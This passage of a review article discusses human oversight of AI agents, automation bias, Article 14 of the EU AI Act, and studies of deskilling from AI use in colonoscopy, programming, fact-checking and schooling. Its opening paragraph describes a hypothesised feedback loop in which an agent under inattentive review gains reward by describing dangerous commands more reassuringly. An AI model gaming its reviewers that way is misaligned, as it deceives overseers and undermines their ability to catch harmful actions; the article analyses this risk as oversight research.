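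Careless review weakens the training signal. Suppose an agent earns one point for each approved action, and reviewers approve every safe command. If they catch 80% of dangerous commands, a dangerous command earns 0.2 points on average, so the agent gains 0.8 by choosing a safe one. If they catch 5%, it gains only 0.05. The agent could then earn nearly as much by describing dangerous commands more reassuringly as by choosing safe ones. This could happen without anyone intending it. Mitchell and colleagues present this feedback loop as a risk and do not show that it has happened in a deployed agent.

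#### Objections and replies

One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they learned to judge search results. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns documents for a person to evaluate, while an agent asks them to authorise actions in a plan already under way. They add that agents are changing too quickly for people to keep up. Experienced Claude Code users do seem to have adapted, since they approve fewer actions by hand and interrupt more often. But this doesn't show whether they catch more errors, so it isn't strong evidence for either side.

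Mitchell and colleagues partly agree with another objection, that better tools such as clearer explanations and fuller logs will solve the problem, and they recommend several tools themselves, including batch review and prompts that make people think before approving. But they argue that an explanation only helps someone who is alert and skilled enough to question it, and that it can mislead. Tools also don't stop employers from rewarding speed, scheduling long sessions or assigning reviewers without the right expertise. Mitchell and colleagues therefore want organisations to provide breaks, rotate tasks, have staff practise without AI and avoid choosing reviewers who benefit from approval.

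Auto mode is a partial counterexample, because it caught errors at the same rate however long the session lasted. But it solves the problem by taking most of these decisions away from people, and does not make them better at the ones that remain.

Mitchell and colleagues also respond to the view that oversight will become unnecessary once developers can make AI systems reliably do what people want. They argue that nobody has demonstrated this yet, and that training on human preferences will not achieve it if the people giving feedback are not paying attention.

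### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

European law will require human oversight for AI systems that it classes as high-risk, such as some of those used in hiring. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the current text. Providers, the companies that supply these systems, must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

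- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene or halt it safely with a "stop" button or something similar.

For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Some police, migration and border uses are exempt.

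Under amendments that came into force in July 2026, these duties will not apply until 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products, according to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*. Most everyday use of a coding agent would probably fall outside the high-risk category.

The EU AI Act takes the unusual step of naming automation bias in law (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025). It requires providers to enable people to be aware of the bias, but awareness may not change what people do. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 70% of developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. These results give no reason to expect that a warning would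 be enough to make people review actions closely, although the survey cannot show cause and effect, and these developers were aware of risks from agents, not necessarily of their own bias.

Ben Green, who studies government use of algorithms, argued in 2022 that rules requiring human oversight assume abilities that people often lack. Citing Green, Gaube and colleagues say that oversight may not be humanly possible in some settings. They warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, in which a person is responsible for preventing harm but has no real power to do so.

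This criticism only partly applies to Article 14, which requires systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively and does not simply put a person in charge. But it does not define "effectively" or set a minimum rate for catching errors. Gaube and colleagues would judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. By that standard, a provider would need evidence that overseers stop errors, which it could get, for example, by testing them with planted errors.

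## What using AI does to people's skill

Tests with planted errors can measure how many mistakes overseers catch today, but not whether the same people will catch as many after years of working with AI, or whether trainees who have always had AI will learn to catch them at all. Both questions concern unassisted performance, which is how well a person does the task without AI.

### Lost skill, missing skill and lower effort

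In *AI as Teammate*, Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues (2026) distinguish three ways AI could weaken the skills of doctors in training. Deskilling is losing a skill through disuse. Never-skilling is failing to acquire a skill because AI did the work that would have built it. Mis-skilling is learning something wrong that seems like real learning, for example from a misleading AI explanation.

People may also do worse without AI because they have got used to help and don't try as hard. This drop in effort could wear off within a day, whereas a lost skill takes practice to rebuild.

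To tell these explanations apart, researchers could randomly assign experienced people and novices to work with or without AI for several months. They would test everyone without AI at the start, immediately after the AI goes away and again some weeks later, with new cases each time, and pay some people for accuracy. Each explanation predicts a different result:

| Explanation | Expected result in the tests without AI |
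|---|---|
| Deskilling | Experienced people who used AI do worse than before and worse than those who did not use it, and still do so weeks later |
| Never-skilling | Novices who used AI improve less than novices who practised without it, though they may not get worse |
| Lower effort | People who used AI do worse at first, but catch up after a break or when accuracy pays |

The group without AI is essential because performance can also fall when cases get harder or people get busier. No study so far has had all these features, so each cannot rule out at least one of the explanations.

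### Why results with AI are a poor guide

Suppose an AI is right in 95% of cases and two people accept all its answers. Both score 95%, even if one would score 85% alone and the other 55%, so their assisted work doesn't show who is more skilled. If they sometimes overrule the AI, their results give a little evidence of their skill, but only in those cases.

*When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) argues that programmers can produce the same work with AI whether they use it to support their practice or to replace it. Yao studied competitive programmers' practice records for signs of AI use, such as more solutions that were right first time and fewer quick retries. Among those who reached a major contest, programmers whose habits had shifted most in this direction tended to do better without AI. This does not show that AI improved their skill, because people who had used AI to replace their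 practice may have failed to qualify. Yao thinks this screening explains the pattern.

People who perform worse after AI is taken away have not necessarily lost skill. Someone who scores 90% with AI and 70% without it may have scored 70% before ever using it. Trattner (2026), in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, therefore separates what a tool adds while people have it from how earlier use affects their later performance. In an example from *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), students scored much higher on assignments for which AI was available than on supervised exams without it. But exams also differ from assignments in format, timing and stakes, so the gap alone cannot show what AI did to their learning.

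### Colonoscopy in Poland

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel and looks for growths, including adenomas, which can turn into cancer. Some clinics use AI that marks suspected growths on the screen. A standard measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of procedures in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021. The system switched on or off automatically depending on the date, so doctors still did some procedures without it. In these unassisted procedures, the detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) in the three months before the AI arrived to 22.4% (145 of 648) in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000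 colonoscopies and averaged nearly 28 years' experience.

#### Other explanations for the fall

The researchers did not randomly assign doctors to use AI, and the patients differed between the two periods. Those in the later period were slightly younger, which lowers the expected detection rate, and more of them were men, which raises it. Adjusting for age and sex hardly changed the result, so these differences do not explain it.

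Differences that the researchers could not measure might explain the fall in adenoma detection. Poland suspended its national colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of procedures in the study, with and without AI, rose from 795 before the centres introduced AI to 1,382 afterwards. The extra patients may have had fewer adenomas, or busier doctors may have looked less carefully. The study had no data on withdrawal time, the time a doctor spends inspecting the bowel while pulling the camera back out.

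The results with AI add to this doubt. Doctors using it found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than before it was introduced, although the difference was not statistically significant after adjustment. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI because the doctors working without it in those trials had got worse. But detection would also have fallen both with and without AI if the later patients had fewer adenomas.

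Critics' further objection that other measures did not clearly fall, which Margondai and colleagues report, is weaker than it sounds. The average number of adenomas per procedure fell from 0.54 to 0.43, a drop of about 20%, which is almost the same proportion as the drop in the detection rate. This drop was not statistically significant (p = 0.071) because the measure is less precise. The number of advanced adenomas, which are more dangerous, stayed at about 0.06 per procedure, but doctors found only about 90 of them in total, too few for the study to reliably detect a 20% fall.

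Budzyń and colleagues raise the possibility of regression to the mean, in which unusually high results tend to be followed by more ordinary ones. Detection fell most at the two centres that started with the highest rates. Regression to the mean could explain the larger falls there, but it does not easily explain why the average across all four fell.

#### Whether the doctors lost skill

Even if AI caused the fall, three months seems a short time for doctors with decades of experience to forget how to recognise an adenoma. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less motivated and focused when the AI was off. This would be lower effort rather than deskilling, despite the paper's title, though it would be just as bad for a patient whose adenoma the doctor missed.

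van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter with the same title as the study, offer another interpretation, which they call skill reallocation. Doctors who expect the AI to spot growths may spend less attention on watching for them and more on exposing the whole surface of the bowel or deciding which growths matter. This could be a sensible division of work on days when the AI is on, but it leaves a gap when the AI is off. The study did not measure whether the doctors got better at anything else. In their reply to this and other letters, Budzyń and colleagues described their work as "hypothesis-generating" and called for trials to find out whether the effect is real.

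### Colonoscopy in Norway

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through three periods: before they used AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. The doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies, 3,274 of them without AI. Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change in the doctors' detection without AI. Yuichi Mori worked on both studies.

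| | Poland | Norway |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19, each with over 2,000 earlier procedures | 6 with over 1,000 earlier procedures and 7 with 100 to 1,000 |
| Unassisted procedures | 1,443 | 3,274 |
| Timing of the later procedures | While doctors were using AI on other days | After AI was no longer available |
| What counted as detection | At least one adenoma or cancer of any size | At least one polyp of 5 mm or more |
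| Detection before and after | 28.4% and 22.4% | Experienced: 28.3% and 27.2%. Less experienced: 31.9% and 36.3% |
| Odds ratio (95% interval) | 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89) | Experienced: 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12). Less experienced: 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34) |

An odds ratio below 1 means that the odds of finding a growth were lower in the later period. The less experienced Norwegian doctors' combined detection rate rose, mainly because the better detectors did more of the later procedures. The four doctors with the highest initial rates did 56% of the group's procedures in the first period and 88% in the last. The group's odds ratio, which allows for differences between doctors, is close to 1. It does not allow for changes in their patients, who were older in the last period and less likely to have inflammatory bowel disease. Both changes make a polyp more likely, so they could have hidden a small loss of skill.

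#### Why the results could differ

The most important difference between the studies is timing. The Polish doctors switched between working with and without AI, so they may have relaxed on the days without it. The Norwegian doctors had lost access altogether and had months to readjust. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect in the Polish study may disappear once doctors stop using AI. That fits both results, but neither study tested it by following the same doctors from intermittent use of AI to none.

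The studies also counted different things. The Norwegian measure leaves out polyps smaller than 5 mm. If less attentive doctors mainly miss tiny polyps, detection could have fallen in Norway without changing this measure. Doctors also estimated the sizes themselves, and Pedersen and colleagues think less experienced doctors may have overestimated them. Larger polyps matter more to patients, though, so a lack of change in those is reassuring.

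The experienced Norwegian doctors may not have relied on the AI much. They found polyps in 26.7% of procedures while using it, slightly fewer than before. Removing a tool may have little effect on people who weren't benefiting from it. Among the less experienced doctors, detection rose from 31.9% to 39.5% while they used AI, so they provide a better test of what happens when people lose a tool that was helping them.

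However, those doctors were still learning, and their procedures in the first and last periods were an average of 17 months apart. Ordinary improvement over that time could have hidden some loss of skill. They might also have improved more without AI, which would be never-skilling. Pedersen and colleagues cite earlier research in which trainees' detection rates levelled off after about 300 procedures, so there may have been little improvement for AI to prevent. Comparing them with trainees who never used AI would have settled this. The same problem affects a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, which also found no decline in unassisted detection.

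#### How precise the results are

The Norwegian study found no significant change in experienced doctors' detection rate, but it can't rule out a fall of about five percentage points, only slightly less than the six-point fall in Poland. The lower end of the interval (0.76) corresponds to a fall from 28.3% to about 23%. The results for less experienced doctors are similarly uncertain, partly because three of the seven did 25 procedures or fewer once they no longer had the AI.

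The difference between the Polish and Norwegian results could be due to chance, since a rough comparison of the odds ratios for experienced doctors gives a p-value of about 0.07. Together, the two studies make a large and lasting loss of skill after a few months of AI use seem unlikely. A smaller loss is still possible, as is a temporary one while doctors switch between working with and without AI.

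### Experiments on problem solving

Randomized experiments remove many of these doubts, although they have been much shorter. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,222 people for three experiments lasting about 15 minutes each. Participants solved fraction problems in two of the experiments and answered questions about short texts in the third. Some had GPT-5 in a sidebar and could type "answer?" to get the solution. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone the same three final problems.

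| Final problems, without AI | Solved by people who had used AI | Solved by people who had not | Skipped by people who had used AI | Skipped by people who had not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The 17-point gap in the first experiment is probably larger than the true effect. The researchers excluded people who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, to remove those who could not do basic fractions. But people with AI could pass this test by copying its answers. The rule removed only 3% of the group with AI but 26% of the group without it, which left more weak solvers in the AI group.

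The second experiment fixed this by testing everyone on three easy problems before the AI appeared and using the results to decide whom to exclude. It also gave people without AI a sidebar of worked solutions, which disappeared when the other group lost the AI, so that both groups had to adjust to a change on the screen. The gap fell to six points but was still statistically significant, while the difference in skipping was no longer significant.

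#### Whether people couldn't or didn't try

Skipping a problem is a sign of low effort, since there was no penalty for a wrong answer. In all three experiments, the extra skipping in the AI group was about half as large as the gap in problems solved, so giving up could explain up to about half of that gap. The rest came from wrong answers, which may reflect less practice, less care or both.

People without AI had also spent the session working through 11 or 12 fraction problems, seeing the solution whenever they made a mistake. Some of their advantage may come from what they learned this way. If so, the people with AI had missed a chance to improve their skill, rather than lost any. The researchers tested people immediately, so they can't say whether the gap would have lasted until the next day. People were also paid the same however well they did, and they might have tried harder if mistakes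 had mattered.

#### People who asked for answers

After the second experiment, people in the AI group reported how they had used it. The 61% who had mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarifications solved 76%, close to the 77% for people without AI. These groups had performed similarly on the opening problems, so the results suggest but do not prove that asking for hints is safe and asking for answers is harmful.

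But people chose how to use the AI. The 12% who said they had not used it solved 89% of the final problems, compared with 77% for people who never had access to it. Since neither group had used AI, this gap probably reflects differences between the people, such as motivation. Similar differences could explain part of the low score among people who asked for answers.

In the randomised comparison, access to AI lowered the average score by six points. If all of this harm fell on the 61% who asked for answers, it lowered their scores by about ten points (6 divided by 0.61), slightly less than the 12-point gap between them and the people without AI. This rough calculation suggests that the harm may well be concentrated in this group, but it assumes that AI did not affect the others, which the experiment did not test.

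### Programmers learning something new

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested a skill closer to supervising AI. They gave 52 experienced Python programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a library for running several operations at once. None of the programmers had used Trio before. Half of them, chosen at random, had an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

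Programmers who used AI learned less from the work, scoring an average of 50% compared with 67% for those without AI, according to Anthropic's summary. They finished about two minutes faster, but the difference was not statistically significant. Four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time on the second task, while everyone with AI completed it.

The programmers had no knowledge of Trio to lose, so this is evidence of never-skilling. The gap was largest on questions about debugging, meaning finding and diagnosing faults. Shen and Tamkin think this is because people without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them on their own. People overseeing AI need the same skill to work out why AI-written code is wrong, but they also need to read code, and the gap was smallest on questions about that. The quiz came straight after the tasks and did not test whether people could catch errors in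 an AI's work.

Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings and sorted the people who had AI into six groups according to how they used it:

| How they used the AI | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
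| Had it do all the work | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Started with questions, then handed over the work | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Repeatedly had it find or check for errors | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |

People who used AI to understand the code did about as well as those who had no AI. But the groups were tiny, with the top score coming from only two people. People also chose their own approach, so those who asked good questions may already have been better or keener learners. People who repeatedly had AI debug their code scored low, plausibly because they handed over the task that seems to have taught the others most. But struggling programmers may also have needed help more often.

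The researchers expect a greater loss with coding agents, because people need to think less about what to ask, but this experiment did not test agents. It also covered less than an hour of work with one library, Trio. A programmer who uses Trio for months would have many more chances to learn it, though AI might still do the debugging.

### Whether AI helps people learn to check claims

A fact-checking assistant might teach people what to look for or give them less reason to learn it. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) followed 67 people for four weeks. In each of three sessions, people judged whether four news items, each a headline with an image, were real or fake. They then discussed each item with a chatbot that searched the web and tried to persuade them of the right answer. Finally, they judged new items alone.

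People's accuracy rose by an average of 21% when they had the chatbot's help. But when they judged new items alone afterwards, their accuracy was 15.3% lower in week four than at the start, mainly because they got worse at spotting fakes.

One result suggests that the fall in accuracy after the conversations was not deskilling. People also judged items at the start of each session, before they talked to the chatbot, and their accuracy on these did not change significantly over the four weeks. A lasting loss of skill should have lowered these scores too. The fall could have come from tiredness, or from people trying less hard once the chatbot was gone. However, each person judged only a few items at each point, so the study could easily have missed a modest change.

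As Trattner points out, the study also had no group that spent the four weeks without AI. People may have got bored with the study, or the later fakes may have been harder to spot. It is clearer that the conversations did not noticeably improve people's ability to judge new items, even though the chatbot gave reasons and evidence each time. The researchers had also removed the items the chatbot got wrong before the study began, so people had no practice at catching its errors.

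Trattner describes a study that randomly assigned 552 American adults to practise judging ten health claims in one of three ways. One group saw the AI's verdict first, another saw evidence and recorded a judgement before seeing the verdict, and the third used sources instead of AI. After a median of eight days, 474 participants returned and judged 16 new claims using evidence cards but no AI verdict.

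In the later test, the odds of a right answer were about 21% lower for people who had seen the evidence first than for those who had seen the verdict first. This difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.052), so it is only weak evidence of harm, but it gives no support to the idea that seeing the evidence first teaches people more by making them reach a conclusion themselves. The AI was always right in this study too. The study also had no group that went without practice, so it can't show whether any of the three methods improved or weakened people's ability to check claims.

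People can get better at checking facts through practice, as the raters in the Google DeepMind experiment appeared to do. Nobody has yet measured whether months of checking claims with a fallible AI make people better or worse at noticing its mistakes.

### Effects over years

The experiments with AI are too short to show the effects of years of use, but older automation offers some evidence. Airline pilots have flown with autopilots for decades. According to Margondai and colleagues, a 2014 study by Casner and colleagues found that pilots' manual skills remained largely intact, but that automation had weakened the thinking skills needed to keep track of the flight, diagnose failures and decide what to do next. Another study, which Budzyń and colleagues cite in their reply to the letters, did find a decline in manual skills.

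Bainbridge expected both manual and thinking skills to fade. If thinking skills fade faster, that is a problem for oversight, because someone supervising an AI relies almost entirely on them. For example, a pilot may still be able to land the plane by hand but be slower to notice that the autopilot has failed.

*Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) reports a clearer case of deskilling, because the workers had once had the skills they lacked. Tapani Rinta-Kahila, who studies information systems, examined a group of accountants who had used automated accounting software for more than a decade. When they lost the software, they found they had forgotten how to do several routine parts of their job. However, this was a case study with no comparison group, and the software did not use AI. Forgetting these tasks may also have done little harm while the software worked, though the accountants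 would have been poorly placed to notice its mistakes.

Not every tool weakens its users' skills. Margondai and colleagues cite two reviews, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, in which using calculators improved students' mathematical skills. They also cite research linking habitual use of satellite navigation to a steeper decline in spatial memory over three years. A calculator does the arithmetic but leaves the student to work out which calculation to do, whereas a chatbot can do both. This gives reason to expect AI to have a greater effect on skill, but that effect has not yet been established.

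In the longest study of generative AI that Trattner reviews, Strömberg, Lei and Wu analysed 30 months of data on 26,811 secondary students in China. They estimate that adopting AI raised homework scores but lowered scores in closed-book exams, including later entrance exams. The students chose whether and when to start using AI, so the estimate depends on how well the researchers accounted for other differences between them. A trial in high-school mathematics also found lower unassisted scores after unrestricted AI help. If the estimate for the Chinese students is right, teachers who judged them by their homework would have seen improvement even though the students were learning less.

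## Ways to preserve skill

There are two ways to leave people enough practice while they use AI. Developers can change the help the AI gives, so that it offers hints, questions or part of a solution instead of the answer, or helps less as the user improves. Schools and employers can also limit when people use AI, by scheduling some work without it, rotating staff through unassisted tasks or testing what they can do alone. Most trials have changed the help the AI gives, usually to students. Hospitals and airlines mostly control when people use the technology, and there is much less evidence on whether that works.

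### Hints instead of answers

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes a test of AI hints on nearly a thousand students at a high school in Turkey. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a mathematics topic, then students worked through practice problems and took a closed-book exam on similar problems. Some classes practised with only their books and notes, some also had GPT-4 in a plain chat window, and some also had a tutor built on GPT-4 with instructions to give hints without revealing the answer. The scores below come from the working-paper version, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, and are adjusted for earlier grades and other differences.

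| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score, without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes | 28% | 32% |
| Plain GPT-4 | 42% | 27% |
| Hint tutor | 65% | 32% |

Plain GPT-4 raised practice scores by about half and lowered exam scores by about a sixth. The hint tutor removed nearly all of this harm. Its users scored more than twice as high in practice as students with a textbook, but no better in the exam. Allowing for chance, the tutor's true effect on exam scores could be anything from a loss of about three percentage points to a gain of two.

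Besides being designed to give hints, the tutor had correct solutions and notes on common mistakes supplied by teachers, while plain GPT-4 got the practice problems right only 51% of the time. Some students who used plain GPT-4 may therefore have done badly because they had learned from wrong answers. Bastani and colleagues checked whether exam scores fell most on the kinds of problem that GPT-4 often got wrong, and concluded that the main cause was students using it as a "crutch". The students' most common message to it was "What is the answer?" A rough calculation from the researchers' estimates suggests that about two thirds of the harm would have remained if GPT-4 had always been right, but the estimates are too imprecise to rule out that none of it would have.

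Hints can increase learning, as well as prevent harm, when students would otherwise have no help. Pardos and Bhandari (2024), in *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, gave 274 people algebra or statistics problems with hints from ChatGPT, hints from human tutors or no hints. Those given ChatGPT's hints learned significantly more than those given none, and about as much as those given human hints. The Turkish students without AI still had their books and notes, which are harder to improve on than no help.

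Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found six experiments, including the Turkish one, that steered people towards different ways of using the same AI tool. In four of them, steering people to do more of the thinking themselves raised later test scores by between 0.13 and 0.78 standard deviations. The gain in the Turkish trial is relative to plain GPT-4, however, so almost all of it is avoided harm. In one of the other two experiments, a tutor that guided students step by step did no better than ordinary ChatGPT. In the other, written advice led students to paste questions into the AI less but did not raise their exam scores.

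Results in programming are also mixed. *AI literacy over tool design* (2026) compared unrestricted AI with a coach that gave students a limited number of hints. Between weeks 2 and 7 of the course, the two groups improved about equally on a test of concepts, although students with the coach became more confident. Some of these students used most of their hints on the first problems. In *HelpCoach* (2026), people whose tool guided them towards asking for specific help gained 1.9 points on a knowledge test, compared with 0.3 for people using a baseline tool. The reported statistics suggest that only around 30 people took part.

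### Help that adapts to the user

Teachers often give less help as a student improves. An AI tutor could do the same by giving a full worked solution at first, then half of one, then a single hint and finally no help. To do this well, it needs a measure of what the student can do alone, and scores earned with its help are a poor one. Judged by such scores, the students in Turkey who had the hint tutor would have looked twice as capable as their classmates.

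A trial in Taipei adapted the difficulty of the problems rather than the amount of help. According to the Mack Institute's *Hamsa Bastani and Angel Tsai-Hsuan Chung On More Effective Classroom AI*, students at ten high schools took a five-month Python course with an AI tutor that did not give answers. Some worked through a fixed sequence of problems. For the others, an algorithm chose when to make the problems harder, based on their work and their conversations with the tutor. The second group scored 0.15 standard deviations higher in the final exam. This suggests that an AI can improve unassisted performance by keeping the work at the right level of difficulty, though it doesn't show that gradually reducing help works.

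A professional may need different amounts of help in different fields. In *Capability-Conditioned Scaffolding for Professional Human–LLM Collaboration*, Yang and Ma (2026) propose that an AI should not intervene when specialists work in their own field, but should warn them more about its limits when they work in others. When the user was described as a specialist in language technology, their system intervened on 1 of 30 computing questions and all 30 medical and legal ones. They tested only the system's behaviour, so nobody knows whether these warnings would improve people's judgement or preserve their skill.

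### Who decides when help arrives

Even a tool that can give answers may do less harm if people ask for them less often. Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* with 124 people, who used written clues to put six objects in order. After some puzzles without help, people worked for 20 minutes either alone or with a button that revealed the position of one object. Each click cost 0.1 or 0.18 of a point, and each solved puzzle earned one point, worth 15 cents. Everyone then did more puzzles without help.

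| | No AI | Dearer help | Cheaper help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average requests for help | None available | 3.3 | 6.7 |
| Improvement from first to last phase (correct objects per minute) | 1.95 | 1.66 | 1.32 |
| Time per puzzle in the last phase | 92 seconds | 87 seconds | 112 seconds |

The researchers randomly assigned people to these three groups, so the differences between them are evidence about cause and effect. But there is only weak evidence that cheaper help increased requests, or that people with cheaper help improved less than people who had no AI, because both results pass only a lenient statistical test (one-sided p < 0.10). The clearest result is that people who had received cheaper help were slower in the last phase, though no less accurate.

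People chose whether to ask for help. In the last phase, those who had asked placed 3.42 objects correctly per minute, compared with 3.86 for those who had not. Asking may have weakened their learning, but people who found the puzzles harder may also have asked more. People improved more if they spent a larger share of their time working before they asked, but this too may reflect how hard they found the puzzles. The number of requests did not predict improvement once the researchers allowed for initial ability. The simulated AI was always right, so the experiment did not test whether people could catch its errors.

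A longer trial with chess players gives stronger evidence that help on demand can slow learning. *Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025)* (Glessmer, 2026) reports that 216 chess club members trained at home for 12 weeks. The app alerted everyone to critical positions, and one randomly chosen group could also click a button to see the best move, according to the project's *Research platform overview*. Players without the button improved by 64% and those with it by 30%, according to *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning*, an account by one of the researchers in INSEAD Knowledge.

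Players with the button also played 24% fewer training games. If improvement is proportional to the number of games, this would account for about 15 points of the 34-point gap, so the rest probably reflects how they played. They learned less when they asked for help with positions that were difficult but within their ability. Help with very easy or very hard positions made little difference. The loss in learning was smaller for more motivated players, but not for stronger ones.

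The alerts showed players where to think but not what to do. A code review tool could similarly point to a risky function without describing the fault. However, every player in the trial got the alerts, so the trial can't show whether people learned more with them than they would have by practising without them.

### When ordinary AI use helps people learn

People can sometimes learn with AI without restrictions on how they use it. Contractor and Reyes gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. A randomly chosen group could use any AI tool, and about 70% of them did. On a test without AI straight afterwards, the group with access scored 63.5% and the group without it scored 56.3%. A week later the scores were 53.9% and 50.0%, a difference that could more easily be due to chance (p = 0.068). Students with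 access also broke the rules of the first test more often, which the researchers estimate explains about a fifth of the initial gap.

The time limit may help explain why these students did better while the Turkish students did worse. Students with and without AI spent nearly all of the 35 minutes on the task, but those with AI spent more of that time reading and searching and less of it writing. At home, they might have finished sooner instead. They also used AI mainly to explain ideas, and the tests measured what they knew about a topic, not whether they could solve new problems.

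Students who had AI write for them submitted better essays at first, but their advantage had disappeared a week later, when they wrote without it. Only about six students used AI this way, and they chose to do so. Still, the pattern matches what Liu and colleagues found when comparing people who asked for answers with people who asked for hints, and what Shen and Tamkin saw among programmers.

Other studies are less encouraging. *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026) reports that giving randomly chosen students in a proof course earlier access to AI raised their homework scores but did not detectably improve their scores on the next exam. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* cites a 120-person experiment in which those who had studied with an unrestricted chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower on a surprise test 45 days later than those who had studied traditionally.

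Whether an AI tool preserves skill may also depend on the user's experience. Contractor and Reyes cite a study in which an AI drafting assistant improved the later unassisted work of senior patent lawyers but not that of junior ones. Perhaps the senior lawyers knew enough to learn from the assistant's drafts. If so, a tool that suits an expert could be a poor choice for a trainee.

### Scheduled work without AI

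Aviation has the most established system for keeping people in practice. Bastani and colleagues report that overreliance on autopilot led the US Federal Aviation Administration to recommend that pilots use it less. Airline pilots must also pass simulator tests every six months, according to the Association of American Medical Colleges article *Could using AI erode a doctor's ability to think?* Instructors can stage an autopilot failure in a simulator without endangering passengers, so pilots can practise diagnosing the failure as well as flying by hand.

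Medical teachers are trying similar methods. AAMC describes one who sometimes has students solve problems with their laptops closed, and another who tells students to think first and check AI second, which is a form of cognitive forcing. In another AAMC article, a medical educator proposes tools that ask trainees for their answer and then criticise it, instead of supplying one. ACDIS's *AI overuse undermines young doctors’ critical thinking, study finds* reports a recommendation that students regularly study and assess themselves without AI.

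*Hospitals face a new AI dilemma* (Diaz, 2026) reports that hospitals were also adopting safeguards by autumn 2026. Banner Health, an American hospital group, scrutinises every AI tool before it reaches trainees, according to *The AI blind spot reckoning in academic medicine* (Dyrda, 2026). The Brooklyn Hospital Center in New York requires staff to be able to do a task themselves before they use AI for it, according to DistilINFO's *Hospitals Fight AI Over-Reliance With Foundational Skills Rule*. This rule could prevent never-skilling, but someone who meets it on their first day could still lose the skill over the next five years unless the hospital tests them again.

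These accounts give no evidence that any of the measures has preserved skill. Regular tests can reveal a decline, and people who must pass them have a reason to practise, but testing doesn't guarantee that skill will last. The closest experimental support is the older finding that ten minutes of manual monitoring helped people detect later failures, but this concerns attention, not lasting skill. A hospital could get better evidence by randomly choosing which staff do some cases each week without AI, then testing everyone's unassisted performance every six months.

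### Which skills are worth keeping

Practice without AI takes time and often produces worse work. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), students who used AI scored 89% on programming tasks, compared with 69% for those who did not. The AI users also finished one task in about half the time. They remembered less, scoring 39% on a quiz 48 hours later compared with 52% for the other students, but an employer who only needed the finished code might accept that.

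Some skills also become obsolete. In *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026), surgeon Nabil Chehade said he once worried that colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open a patient's abdomen if something went wrong. Fifteen or 20 years later, he said, surgeons could handle many of those complications without opening the abdomen. Robert Wachter, who chairs a department of medicine in San Francisco, told AAMC that it was "fine" to no longer be able to read a map.

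These are good arguments against preserving every skill, but they leave open which ones to keep. A reasonable test is whether people need the skill when the AI fails, or to notice that it has failed. Open surgery may now matter less under this test, though Chehade spoke of "many" complications, not all. A hospital might need only a few surgeons who can still operate that way. Other skills are worth keeping even if the AI is always available, because they may be the only way to notice its errors.

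Colonoscopy with software that marks suspected growths shows how the test works:

| Skill | Needed without AI? | Needed to notice an AI error? | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving the camera to show the whole bowel wall | Yes | Yes, because software cannot mark what the camera has not shown | Keep it, through ordinary work |
| Spotting an unmarked growth | Yes | Yes | Keep it, through deliberate practice |
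| Telling a growth from a harmless fold | Yes | Yes, when the software marks the fold | Keep it, and check it in tests |
| Writing the routine report quickly | No, because a slower report does little harm | No, but the doctor must be able to check an AI's draft | Let it fade |

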